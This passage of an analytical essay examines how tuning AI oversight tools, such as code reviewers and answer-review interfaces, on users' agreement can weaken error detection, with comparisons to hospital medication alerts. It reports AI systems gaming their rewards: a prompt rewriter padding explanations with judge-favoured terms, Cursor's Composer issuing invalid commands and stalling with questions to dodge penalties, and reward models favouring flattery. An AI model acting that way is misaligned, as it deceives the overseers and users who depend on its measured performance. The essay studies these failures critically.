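MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they usually look for the highest score, not just a pass. A designer who sees that cutting a caveat lowered disagreement will probably look for more caveats to cut. In the example above, selection lowers detection by 0.2 points a round. If the designers' new ideas also came to lower detection by an average of 0.2 points before any selection, the total loss would double, and detection would end at about 33%.

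In an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant says that trying several plausible approaches and picking those that look better on a detection test seems better than training an AI directly against the test. But the participant agrees that either method would make the test less likely to work, "potentially much less likely".

Another reply to MacDermott was that training on a test can sometimes be the better choice because it may increase the share of good candidates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing candidate is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of good candidates' pass rate to bad candidates' pass rate. If training raised the share of good candidates from 10% to 60%, then even if every candidate passed, 60% of those passing would be good, compared with MacDermott's 50%. This might happen with the review page if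 designers trying to lower the disagreement rate learned to replace vague claims with evidence that reviewers can check.

A gentler method isn't always safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model, choosing among its outputs and rewriting its instructions. Choosing the best of n outputs can move a system only a limited distance from its starting behaviour. In KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the limit is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.81 for five outputs and 1.40 for ten.

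But the damage also depends on which outputs the scorer gets wrong. In one of Wahi's numerical examples, a system has five possible outputs, and the most common one is worthless but gets a high score. A method that could make only limited changes to the system reduced its true quality from 0.31 to 0.04 while raising its score to 0.87. When the scorer instead overrated rare bad outputs, the same method raised true quality to 0.60. On a review page, the outputs that the scorer overrates, such as more confident sentences, are likely to be close to what the designer already produces.

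### From occasional redesign to training

Selection in actual products ranges from gentle to very strong. It is gentlest when a team redesigns only occasionally, comparing two or three pages over a few hundred reviews. Luck largely decides the winner, and if detection drops, one bad edit is a more likely cause than a gradual build-up.

Repeated A/B tests select more strongly because they have more traffic and more rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day test, and seven of the eight new versions increased user engagement. Version 11 increased the depth of engagement, a measure of how much active users engaged, by 18.2%. Meta was optimizing for engagement, not approval of someone's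 work, but its results show that a company can keep improving its chosen measure for many rounds.

Meta also trained each version, which is closer to strong selection. For version 12, a reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on user conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for versions that did well. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard for the reward model's scores, and capped this rate at 65% for later versions.

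Meta also decided not to train directly on models that predicted users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to an earlier clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. It also tended to favour flattery, because users often reacted at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Meta used two of the predictors only to help choose among candidate replies for its training data. This gives some practical support to MacDermott's claim that selecting on a flawed signal is safer than training on it.

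A learned filter decides whether to show each output, so it can act thousands of times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which an outside researcher found in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain think the score probably predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion. Tools that rank code review comments by developers' past reactions are similar. Such a filter can't write a persuasive explanation, but on a review page it might hide a kind of warning that reviewers usually dismiss, even on the rare occasion when the warning is right.

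The strongest selection comes from training the system that writes the output. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model, Tab, this way. In a simplified version of the method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted.

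Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update, so it could complete ten rounds in a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model seems to have improved mainly by leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. That is probably a real benefit, but accepting a line of autocomplete takes much less judgement than approving a finished change.

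According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot was "optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". GitHub later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it added other measures, including how much accepted code programmers kept.

Premise 4 is therefore weak for a small team with a few redesigns and a few hundred reviews. It is plausible for a company that runs frequent tests on heavy traffic, if accepted errors are costly. It is strongest when a company trains a model on reviewers' decisions.

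### When AI writes the explanations

If a language model writes the page's explanations, producing new versions takes almost no effort. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes this point about research, where AI lets people try more times for a good benchmark score and report only the best result.

Adding versions can weaken selection if the total number of reviews stays the same, because each version then gets fewer reviews. The original example used about 80,000 reviews a round. If the team divided them among 100 versions instead of five, each version would get 800 reviews, and the noise would rise to 1.3 points. Selection would then reduce detection by 0.16 points a round, compared with 0.20 points with five versions.

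That limit disappears if another model predicts how reviewers will react, because the team can then score any number of versions without showing them to anyone. The predictor's mistakes then replace random error in the scores and, unlike random error, don't average out over many rounds.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes revision loops in a system that reviewed contracts. One model rewrote the system's instructions, and another judged whether the system's explanations matched those of human experts. The rewriting model began to wrap every explanation in standard phrases full of terms the judge rewarded, though nobody had told it which terms those were. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. The loops usually ran for only about five rounds, so selection doesn't need many rounds when an AI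 proposes the changes and the scorer has a weakness that is easy to exploit. Human reviewers may be harder to sway with vocabulary alone.

Training the explanation writer on approvals selects more strongly than a designer's revisions do, because a trained writer can adapt to each code change. A designer who cuts a caveat removes it from every page, while a trained writer could learn to keep the caveats that reviewers ignore and drop those that lead to rejections, which are often the useful ones.

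If the company also trains the coding agent on approvals, the agent will write different code. Suppose that before this training, 10% of its changes contain obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 5% contain subtle errors, of which they catch 20%. Overall, they catch 60% of errors and accept 6 per 100 changes. Training penalizes obvious errors most. If it eliminates them and leaves subtle errors at 5%, reviewers accept only 4 errors per 100 changes, which is an improvement even though the detection rate drops to 20%. If subtle errors instead rise to 8% as the obvious ones disappear, reviewers accept 6.4 errors per 100 changes, slightly more than before training, while the disagreement rate falls from 17.5% to 10.8%.

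Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways the agent learned to avoid bad scores. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

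Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will complain, and each complaint helps fix the reward. They also check new versions against separate tests before release and track whether the agent's edits stay in the code. Code that survives for weeks is better evidence than a click on "approve". But these safeguards work only for faults that someone notices in time. A programmer will quickly notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but code that charges a customer twice when the bank's reply is lost can stay in place until a reply is lost.

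## Review tools tuned on users' reactions

Cursor and GitHub tuned systems that write code, but the argument's first premise is about tools that help people judge an AI's work. The premise is that toolmakers revise these tools based on disagreement rates. Some toolmakers have published enough detail to check this. One research system chooses explanations based on whether people adopt a machine's answer, and several companies tune AI code reviewers partly on whether programmers act on the comments. A Microsoft team, by contrast, redesigned an interface to help people find errors.

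### Choosing explanations that convince

The closest match to the revision loop is Ardent, an algorithm that Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, built for people who make decisions with help from a machine-learning model. Ardent changes neither the model nor the explanations. It decides only which kinds of explanation a person sees, and in what order:

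1. The person looks at a case and says what they intend to do.
2. The model proposes an action, which may be the same or different.
3. Ardent shows an explanation of the proposal. A person who is still unconvinced can ask for another kind.
4. The person makes a final decision.
5. Ardent updates its estimates of how convincing each kind of explanation is, and moves on to the next case.

Ardent receives only the final decision as feedback. Its objective is to maximise the number of times this decision matches the model's proposal, which amounts to minimising the disagreement rate.

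To do this, Ardent needs a theory of how explanations change minds. It assumes that a person gives each action a a probability b(a) of being the best one, and that an explanation e of case x changes these probabilities by a factor q:

new b(a) ∝ old b(a) · q(e, x, a)

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a blurry picture shows a truck, and an explanation makes "truck" four times as plausible relative to everything else. The odds go from 20:80 to 80:80, or 50%. Ardent can't observe q directly, so it keeps many guesses about it and gives more weight to those that fit past decisions. For each case it picks one guess at random, with higher-weighted guesses more likely to be picked, and first shows the explanation that most favours the model's answer under that guess. It therefore mostly repeats what has worked but still tries alternatives.

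This rule does not depend on whether the proposal is right. Chan and colleagues hoped that explanations of a wrong proposal would look like nonsense and discourage people from accepting it. To limit manipulation, they allowed only standard explanation methods. But the objective does not reward Ardent when a person rejects a wrong proposal.

Their first test was a simulation of doctors choosing treatments. No explanation could sway the simulated doctors when they were sure, and only the one favouring the right treatment could sway them when they were unsure. Under these assumptions, persuasion could hardly do harm, and accuracy in the unsure cases rose from 75% to 95%.

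The second test is more informative. Thirty-two volunteers sorted 70 low-resolution pictures into categories such as "frog" and "truck". Chan and colleagues had picked many pictures that people or neural networks find difficult. Ardent could choose from five kinds of explanation, including highlighted parts of the picture and similar pictures from the model's training data. In one example, a participant mistook a frog for a ginger cat but was willing to reconsider after seeing a similar picture of a frog.

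| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
| People with the kind of explanation they said they preferred | 75.7% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with explanations chosen by Ardent | 83.4% |

Tuning for adoption therefore made people more accurate, even though the model was right only half the time. This result is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. It is also surprising, because if Ardent had fully achieved its objective, people would have copied every answer and scored 50%.

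The task probably explains much of this. People chose an answer before seeing the model's, and they could check a proposal just by looking at the picture again. A photo of a similar frog may help someone recognise a frog, but it won't do much to convince them that an obvious ship is a frog. Ardent also had only five kinds of explanation to choose from, and none was written to persuade. Fatigue may also have mattered, since people with Ardent looked at 31.4% fewer explanations and may have reached a useful one before losing patience.

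Chan and colleagues don't report how often people adopted wrong proposals, but the accuracy figures give an upper limit. People with Ardent gave wrong final answers for 16.6% of pictures, and the model was wrong on 50%. People therefore adopted at most 33% of the model's wrong answers, a limit they would reach only if all their mistakes came from following it. The same calculation gives at most 48% with explanations in random order.

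People could still have caught fewer of the model's errors with Ardent. With random explanations, they might have been right on 74% of the pictures that the model got right and 78% of those it got wrong. With Ardent, they might have been right on 96% and 71%. Both pairs fit the reported accuracies to within rounding. The study shows that tuning for adoption can improve decisions overall, but not how it affects the detection of errors. Also, a reviewer of the payment code can't see the double charge just by taking a second look.

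### When the AI is the critic

With AI code reviewers, the roles are reversed. The tool reads a pull request and comments on possible faults, and the programmer who wrote the code decides what to do about them. Disagreeing with the AI therefore means dismissing a warning. A company that tunes the tool to reduce dismissals may suppress correct warnings.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira and the code-hosting service Bitbucket, has described a filter of this kind. A language model drafts comments on a pull request, and a smaller model, the comment ranker, helps select which ones to post. Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether the programmer later changed the line of code it referred to. The ranker scores each new comment from 0 to 1 for how likely such a change is. The tool posts only comments that score above a threshold,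 which Atlassian set through A/B tests.

The ranker receives only the text of the comment, not the code, so it can't distinguish a correct warning about a double charge from an incorrect one with the same wording. It can learn which kinds of comment programmers tend to act on. This fits the product's stated purpose, since Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes the tool as targeting the issues that developers most often act on.

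Some of what the ranker learns may be about style. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 other AI review tools and found that short comments and comments containing code were more likely to lead to changes. Such comments may be better or just easier to apply.

Atlassian also used the programmers' reactions to decide when the ranker needed fixing. When the company extended the tool to all its own code, the share of comments that programmers acted on fell from about 40% to 33%. Atlassian retrained the ranker on a larger, more varied set of comments, and the share returned to about 40%. This was probably a real improvement, because the first version was trained on only a few projects. But the share would also have fallen if the new programmers had been more inclined to dismiss good comments, and retraining would then have trained the ranker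 to withhold those comments.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of the tool's use at Atlassian, during which it posted more than 54,000 comments. Pull requests with comments from the tool took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, while those without took 20.73 hours. They also received fewer comments from people, an average of 2.87 compared with 4.45. Both measures also fell in a separate analysis of weekly data from before and after the tool was introduced.

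Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the fall in human comments as a lighter workload, but it could also mean that human reviewers looked less carefully after the tool had reviewed the code. The tool seems unlikely to have made the same comments first, since on a benchmark of past pull requests it made at least one comment that matched a human reviewer's in place and meaning in only 7% of cases. The study doesn't count the faults that reached the finished code, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

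Atlassian does check one aspect of correctness by having another language model judge whether a comment fits the code before the ranker scores it. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed each filter in turn and found that the ranker made much more difference than the correctness check, so they recommend prioritizing filters like the ranker. But they measured the difference by how closely the tool's comments resembled human ones, so a correct warning that no human reviewer had thought of would score badly.

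*HalluJudge* (2026) presents a separate method for detecting comments that don't match the code. As part of the evaluation, its developers tested it in everyday use by comparing its verdicts with programmers' reactions to 557 comments, because labelling that many by hand wasn't feasible.

### The case for a quieter tool

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give a strong defence of filtering out comments that people dismiss. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, their paper on OpenAI's code reviewer, they argue that safety measures often fail because they are impractical, and that people will bypass a slow or noisy tool. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real faults the tool points out) in return for higher precision (the share of its comments that are right).

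A review tool that finds fewer faults could protect people better if programmers read more of its comments. Suppose a noisy version of the tool comments on 80% of faults, but after weeks of false alarms programmers read only 40% of its comments. They then learn of 32% of the faults. If a quieter version comments on only 60% of faults but programmers read 90% of its comments, they learn of 54%.

The defence depends on how strongly noise discourages programmers from reading comments. If they still read 70% of the noisy version's comments, they would learn about 56% of faults, and the quieter version would be slightly worse. But the general concern that noise leads people to ignore warnings is well founded, and hospitals have had this problem with medication alerts for years.

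*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes the same experience at Uber, where engineers began to ignore an AI reviewer that raised too many false alarms. The engineers gave poor ratings to comments about readability, style and minor changes to logging, and good ratings to comments about incorrect code and missing error handling. So programmers' reactions do carry information about which comments matter, and a company would be foolish to ignore those reactions.

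OpenAI's team expresses the aim as a formula. A comment is worth posting when this is positive:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The C terms are the loss that a correct comment prevents, the effort of checking it, and the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a warning about the lost bank reply would save 300 minutes of repair work if correct, takes 30 minutes to check, and wastes another 10 minutes through annoyance and distraction if wrong. If it has a 30% chance of being correct, its value is 90 − 30 − 7 = 53 minutes. It would be worth posting even with a 13% chance of being correct. A comment about a typo might have a 95% chance of being correct and still not be worth posting, because it saves less time than it takes to read.

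A tool that followed this formula would keep many warnings that are usually wrong, provided the faults they describe are serious. The formula's terms are hard to estimate, because a log of programmers' reactions records whether someone changed the code, but not whether the comment was correct or how much damage it prevented. A filter that requires, say, a 40% chance of a code change would remove the warning about the bank's reply, despite its value of 53 minutes.

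Besides counting users' reactions, OpenAI had people grade the tool's comments on open-source code for correctness and importance, and measured recall on known faults in its own code. Giving the tool access to the whole codebase and letting it run code improved both precision and recall, so a company doesn't always have to give up one to improve the other. Teams can also adjust how much the tool reports, so a payments team could ask for more warnings than a team working on a prototype.

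As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, though, the recall test covers only faults that an earlier version of the tool had flagged and people had confirmed. If the earlier version missed a fault, or programmers wrongly dismissed the comment about it, the fault wouldn't be in the test. The test therefore probably under-represents the warnings that tuning on reactions is most likely to remove.

Uber uses a similar safeguard. It sets its confidence thresholds partly on engineers' feedback and suppresses categories of comment that engineers have found unhelpful, but it also measures precision and recall on a collection of code changes with known faults, labelled by people. If a new filter suppressed true warnings, recall would fall, as long as the collection contained faults of that kind. Roy Choudhary and colleagues also used the collection to choose which language models would write and grade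 the comments.

### What counts as acting on a comment

All these companies report how often programmers act on the tool's comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes another deployment, at the appliance maker Beko. The companies count in different ways:

| Tool | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | The programmer changes the line | 38.7% | 44.45% |
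| OpenAI | The programmer responds with a code change | 52.7% | Not given |
| Uber | Five new runs of the tool on the final code don't repeat the comment | 65% | 51% |
| Beko | The comment is marked resolved | 73.8% | Not given |

Ranking the tools by these figures would be a mistake. Alenezi (2026) goes further in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, arguing that neither a closed comment nor a changed line is evidence that anyone repaired the fault. In one example, a reviewer points out that a program accepts an order for −3 items. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date but fixes nothing. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another edit fixes the fault completely, but a change elsewhere in the program then brings part of it back.

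Comments on the payment code could be wrongly labeled as successes or failures. If the tool warns about a double charge and the programmer only renames a variable on the flagged line, the comment counts as a success. If the programmer instead prevents duplicate charges by adding a check in another file, the flagged line stays the same and the comment counts as a failure, so a ranker trained on these labels would treat the warning as ignored.

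Alenezi tested this on small programs with known faults and invented edit histories. A rule that treats a fault as fixed once the commented line has changed was wrong in 73% of cases where the fault remained. It also missed 41 real repairs that left the commented line unchanged. A program that ran three tests for each fault, and repeated them whenever relevant code changed, wrongly marked only 11% of remaining faults as fixed. Alenezi wrote misleading edits into the histories, so the 73% isn't an estimate of the error rate for Atlassian's labels or any other product.

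Sun and colleagues found similar evidence in real projects. They took comments on files that programmers had later edited and checked by hand whether the edits addressed the comments. The edits addressed 80% of human comments, but only 36% of comments from AI tools that review specific blocks of code and 26% from tools that review whole files. A change to the same file is weaker evidence that a comment was addressed than a change to the same line, so Atlassian's labels are probably more accurate than these figures suggest. The sample was also small, with 50 comments of each kind.

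Uber's method doesn't depend on which line the programmer changed. But it relies on the tool to detect the fault again if it is still there, so an edit that only hides a fault from the tool would count as a repair.

A programmer may also act on a comment that is wrong. After Beko introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Most practitioners saw a minor improvement in code quality, but *Automated Code Review In Practice* lists faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections among the drawbacks. Some of the 73.8% may therefore reflect overreliance on the tool, and a filter trained on this data would learn to favour convincing comments as well as correct ones.

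### Warnings that take an hour to check

If these labeling mistakes were random, they would mostly make the filter less precise. A systematic bias against certain true warnings would be more serious, and there is some reason to expect one. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that had seemed wrong at first. She found that the tool was right only after an hour of close checking. A programmer with less time would have dismissed those comments, and the log would have recorded them as bad.

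This suggests that reactions undervalue true warnings that are hard to check. A programmer can confirm a misspelled function name in seconds but may need an hour to confirm that a lost reply causes a double charge. People also need the hard-to-check warnings most, because they are less likely to find those faults themselves.

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 comments, of which 900 are about simple slips and 100 are about rare failures such as the lost reply. Programmers act on half of the comments about slips. Thirty of the comments about rare failures are correct, but programmers recognise and act on only 15. The share acted on is 465 out of 1,000, or 46.5%. If the company suppresses all the comments about rare failures, the share rises to 50% and the tool looks better. But 15 serious faults that programmers would have fixed stay in the code, and programmers never see the comments about the other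 15, so they have no chance to recognise them.

There is no evidence that this has happened at Atlassian, OpenAI or Uber. Atlassian says that its ranker raised the share of comments acted on while keeping coverage at a similar level, so the tool didn't improve its score just by posting very little. The mix of comments could still have changed. OpenAI has seen fewer cases of finished code later needing a bug fix, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on reactions to comments. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for this, and faults that seldom cause trouble may take a long time to appear in such a count.

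A quieter tool could also affect judgement when it leaves no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the tool in this way. Another risk mentioned in the talk is favouring what OpenAI can measure over what matters.

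The trade between precision and recall makes this worse. Suppose 15% of code changes contain a fault, and compare two versions of a tool:

| | Sensitive version | Quieter version |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that get a comment | 80% | 60% |
| Sound changes that get a comment | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a fault if there is a comment | 41% | 68% |
| Chance of a fault if there is no comment | 4.2% | 6.9% |

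The quieter version's comments are more reliable, and programmers will probably notice this and trust the tool more. But a review without comments is now weaker evidence that the code is sound. If programmers also trust the tool more when it makes no comments, they will check the code less when they should check it more. The tool would then have made them more accepting of faulty code, even without persuasive wording.

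A company can reduce this risk by telling programmers what the tool did and didn't check. For example, "No comments" could become "No comments. Did not test what happens if the bank's reply is lost." This would restore the kind of caveat that the team in the original example removed from its review page.

### A redesign aimed at finding errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, chose between designs largely by how well people found errors. They were redesigning the display of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

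The first study looked at the existing display, which lists the agent's actions at length. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price for a child because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

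The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, and a short text linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
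| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which put most emphasis on the process, had the worst detection rate.

The team built its final interface around the specification, even though people took longest with it. Because two-thirds of the answers in this study were wrong, a team seeking the fewest rejections would probably have chosen the flowchart. With an agent that was wrong only 15% of the time, the same rates would give less disagreement with the specification than with the flowchart (about 10% compared with 13%), because nobody using the specification misjudged a right answer. The revision loop could therefore pick the best or the worst of these designs, depending on how often the agent is wrong. These rates are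 rough because each summary came with different tasks and participants could also answer that they had too little information.

For the third study, the team linked the specification to the full record of the agent's actions and compared this interface with the old display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong. The paper's averages imply the counts in the first two rows of this table:

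| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Disagreement rate | 31% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict than without the new interface. The increase was 0.85 standard deviations (g = 0.85), which researchers usually consider large. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

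Green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The interface put one beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two versions.

A team that tracked disagreement, accuracy and speed would have seen all three improve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could tell that error detection had stalled because they knew which answers were wrong, and they found the false confidence because they asked people how sure they were. Someone who confidently accepts a wrong answer may be less likely to recheck it or ask a colleague, though the researchers didn't test this. The result shows that an interface can produce false confidence even when its designers are trying to help people find errors, so selection for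 agreement isn't the only possible cause.

None of these projects tuned an interface on disagreement over several rounds and measured how well people detected errors after each round. Chan and colleagues came closest with Ardent but reported only overall accuracy. Premise 1 is well supported for some real tools, most clearly Atlassian's ranker, but the claim that such tuning makes people miss more errors still depends on indirect evidence.

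## What hospitals learned from tuning alerts

Medication alerts warn doctors when they order a drug that may be wrong for the patient. Hospitals have been revising these alerts in response to doctors' reactions for much longer than software companies have been revising safety tools this way. Since at least 2003, researchers have published counts of how often doctors dismiss the alerts, and some hospitals use such counts to decide which alerts to change or remove.

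### How an alert works

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Because amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, the hospital's software shows an alert. The doctor can accept the alert and cancel the order, or override it and prescribe the drug anyway. An override may mean that the doctor didn't read the alert, that the patient has taken amoxicillin before without trouble, or that the benefit outweighs the risk. The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians override, is the medical counterpart of the disagreement rate.

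Most of these alerts follow fixed rules. Certified health record systems in the United States have to include them, as *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* notes. Passive alerts just appear on the screen, while interruptive alerts require a response. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for hospital inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which leaves little time to think about each one.

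Hospitals track override rates mainly because of alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm. A high override rate might therefore mean that the alerts are bad, that clinicians have stopped reading them, or both.

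### Similar override rates, opposite problems

At one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. About 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the rate varied widely by alert type. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, and only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

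Outpatient clinics had a lower override rate. Clinicians there overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers who checked the charts for 600 of these overrides judged 53% of them appropriate. Together, these figures imply that clinicians correctly dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25. Two of the alert types are worth comparing:

| Outpatient alerts | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Wrong dismissals per 100 alerts |
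|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| All types | 52.6% | 53% | 25 |

Clinicians override allergy and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, but most of the allergy overrides are justified, while most of the kidney overrides are mistakes. A hospital that silenced every type of alert with an override rate above 75% would turn off both. It would do better to make the allergy alerts rarer and the kidney alerts harder to ignore. The rate at which people disagree with an AI oversight tool is ambiguous in the same way, because either the tool or the person could be wrong.

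A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's figures. In six intensive care units in Boston, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and most of those overrides were appropriate. About half of the overridden alerts that reviewers examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium and had no clinical importance. The hospital's previous software, which its staff had tailored over the years, didn't show these alerts. When the hospital moved to a commercial system in 2015, it lost this tailoring and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

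Reviewers' judgements of whether an override was appropriate seem to be related to what happens to patients. In the same units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. The people who assessed the injuries didn't know how their colleagues had classified the overrides. However, nearly all the injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and many were abnormal heart readings.

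### Judging the alert and the response separately

In 2012, Allison McCoy, a medical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues published a way to separate bad alerts from bad dismissals. Experts read the patient's chart and decide whether the alert should have appeared and whether the clinician responded appropriately. In its simplest form, the framework has four outcomes:

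| | Clinician follows the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is appropriate | Success | Nonadherence |
| Alert is inappropriate | Unintended adverse consequence | Justifiable override |

The override rate combines the two outcomes in the right-hand column. The acceptance rate has the same problem, because it counts following bad advice as a success. Studies that review only overrides, as the outpatient and intensive care studies did, can't detect when doctors follow bad advice.

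McCoy and her colleagues tried the framework on 487 alerts about drugs for patients with sudden kidney damage. According to *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on the work, clinicians at first overrode 82% of the alerts, but the experts judged only 17% of the responses inappropriate. The experts also thought that 391 of the alerts should have appeared. Clinicians overrode 400 alerts, so they must have overridden at least 304 of those 391.

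Many clinicians seem to have dismissed the warning and dealt with the problem later, which would explain why reviewers judged so many of these overrides acceptable. Clinicians changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. In a log of clicks, such overrides would appear as disagreement. The verdicts are somewhat uncertain, because the reviewers initially agreed on only 78% of the responses.

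Logs can also be wrong in the other direction, recording an override as an acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The study also chose 20 frequently overridden alerts to evaluate, on the expectation that these would be less clinically relevant. That expectation is reasonable for the outpatient allergy alerts, but it would have been badly wrong for the kidney alerts.

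### Clickbusters

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called Clickbusters to improve its alerts, including many unrelated to drugs. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, report that the hospital started with 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interruptive ones.

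The organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and ranked each group by its burden on staff:

burden = total firings + 10 × interruptive overrides

For example, the flu vaccination alerts fired 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode interruptive ones 6,681 times. The alerts' burden was therefore 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550, the eleventh highest. The formula gives an override the same weight whether the clinician was right or wrong.

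Volunteers, most of them clinicians with some training in customising the records system, then picked alerts to work on. They earned points for analysing an alert, designing a change, building it and evaluating it. The organisers multiplied these points by a score based on burden and complexity. The winner of each round received a "golden mouse" trophy and a $250 gift card. A smaller prize went to the volunteer with the largest reduction in clicks.

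Overrides therefore influenced which alerts got attention, but didn't determine what was done about them. Volunteers read each alert's rule, looked at cases in which clinicians hadn't accepted it, read any comments the clinicians had left, and checked the medical evidence. They then discussed possible changes with clinical leaders. Of the 84 alerts they reviewed, they modified 42, turned off 10 and left 32 as they were. This is a much safer use of overrides than the revision loop's, because a person with medical knowledge looked for the reason clinicians had overridden an alert before changing it.

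Some of the changes kept the warning but made it less disruptive. One volunteer replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart.

After two rounds, the alerts fired 71,227 fewer times a week, a fall of about 15%. McCoy and colleagues adjusted this figure for the change in alerts that nobody had modified, to avoid counting the effects of seasonal changes or the pandemic. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the reduction, or 57%. Without it, the fall would have been about 6%.

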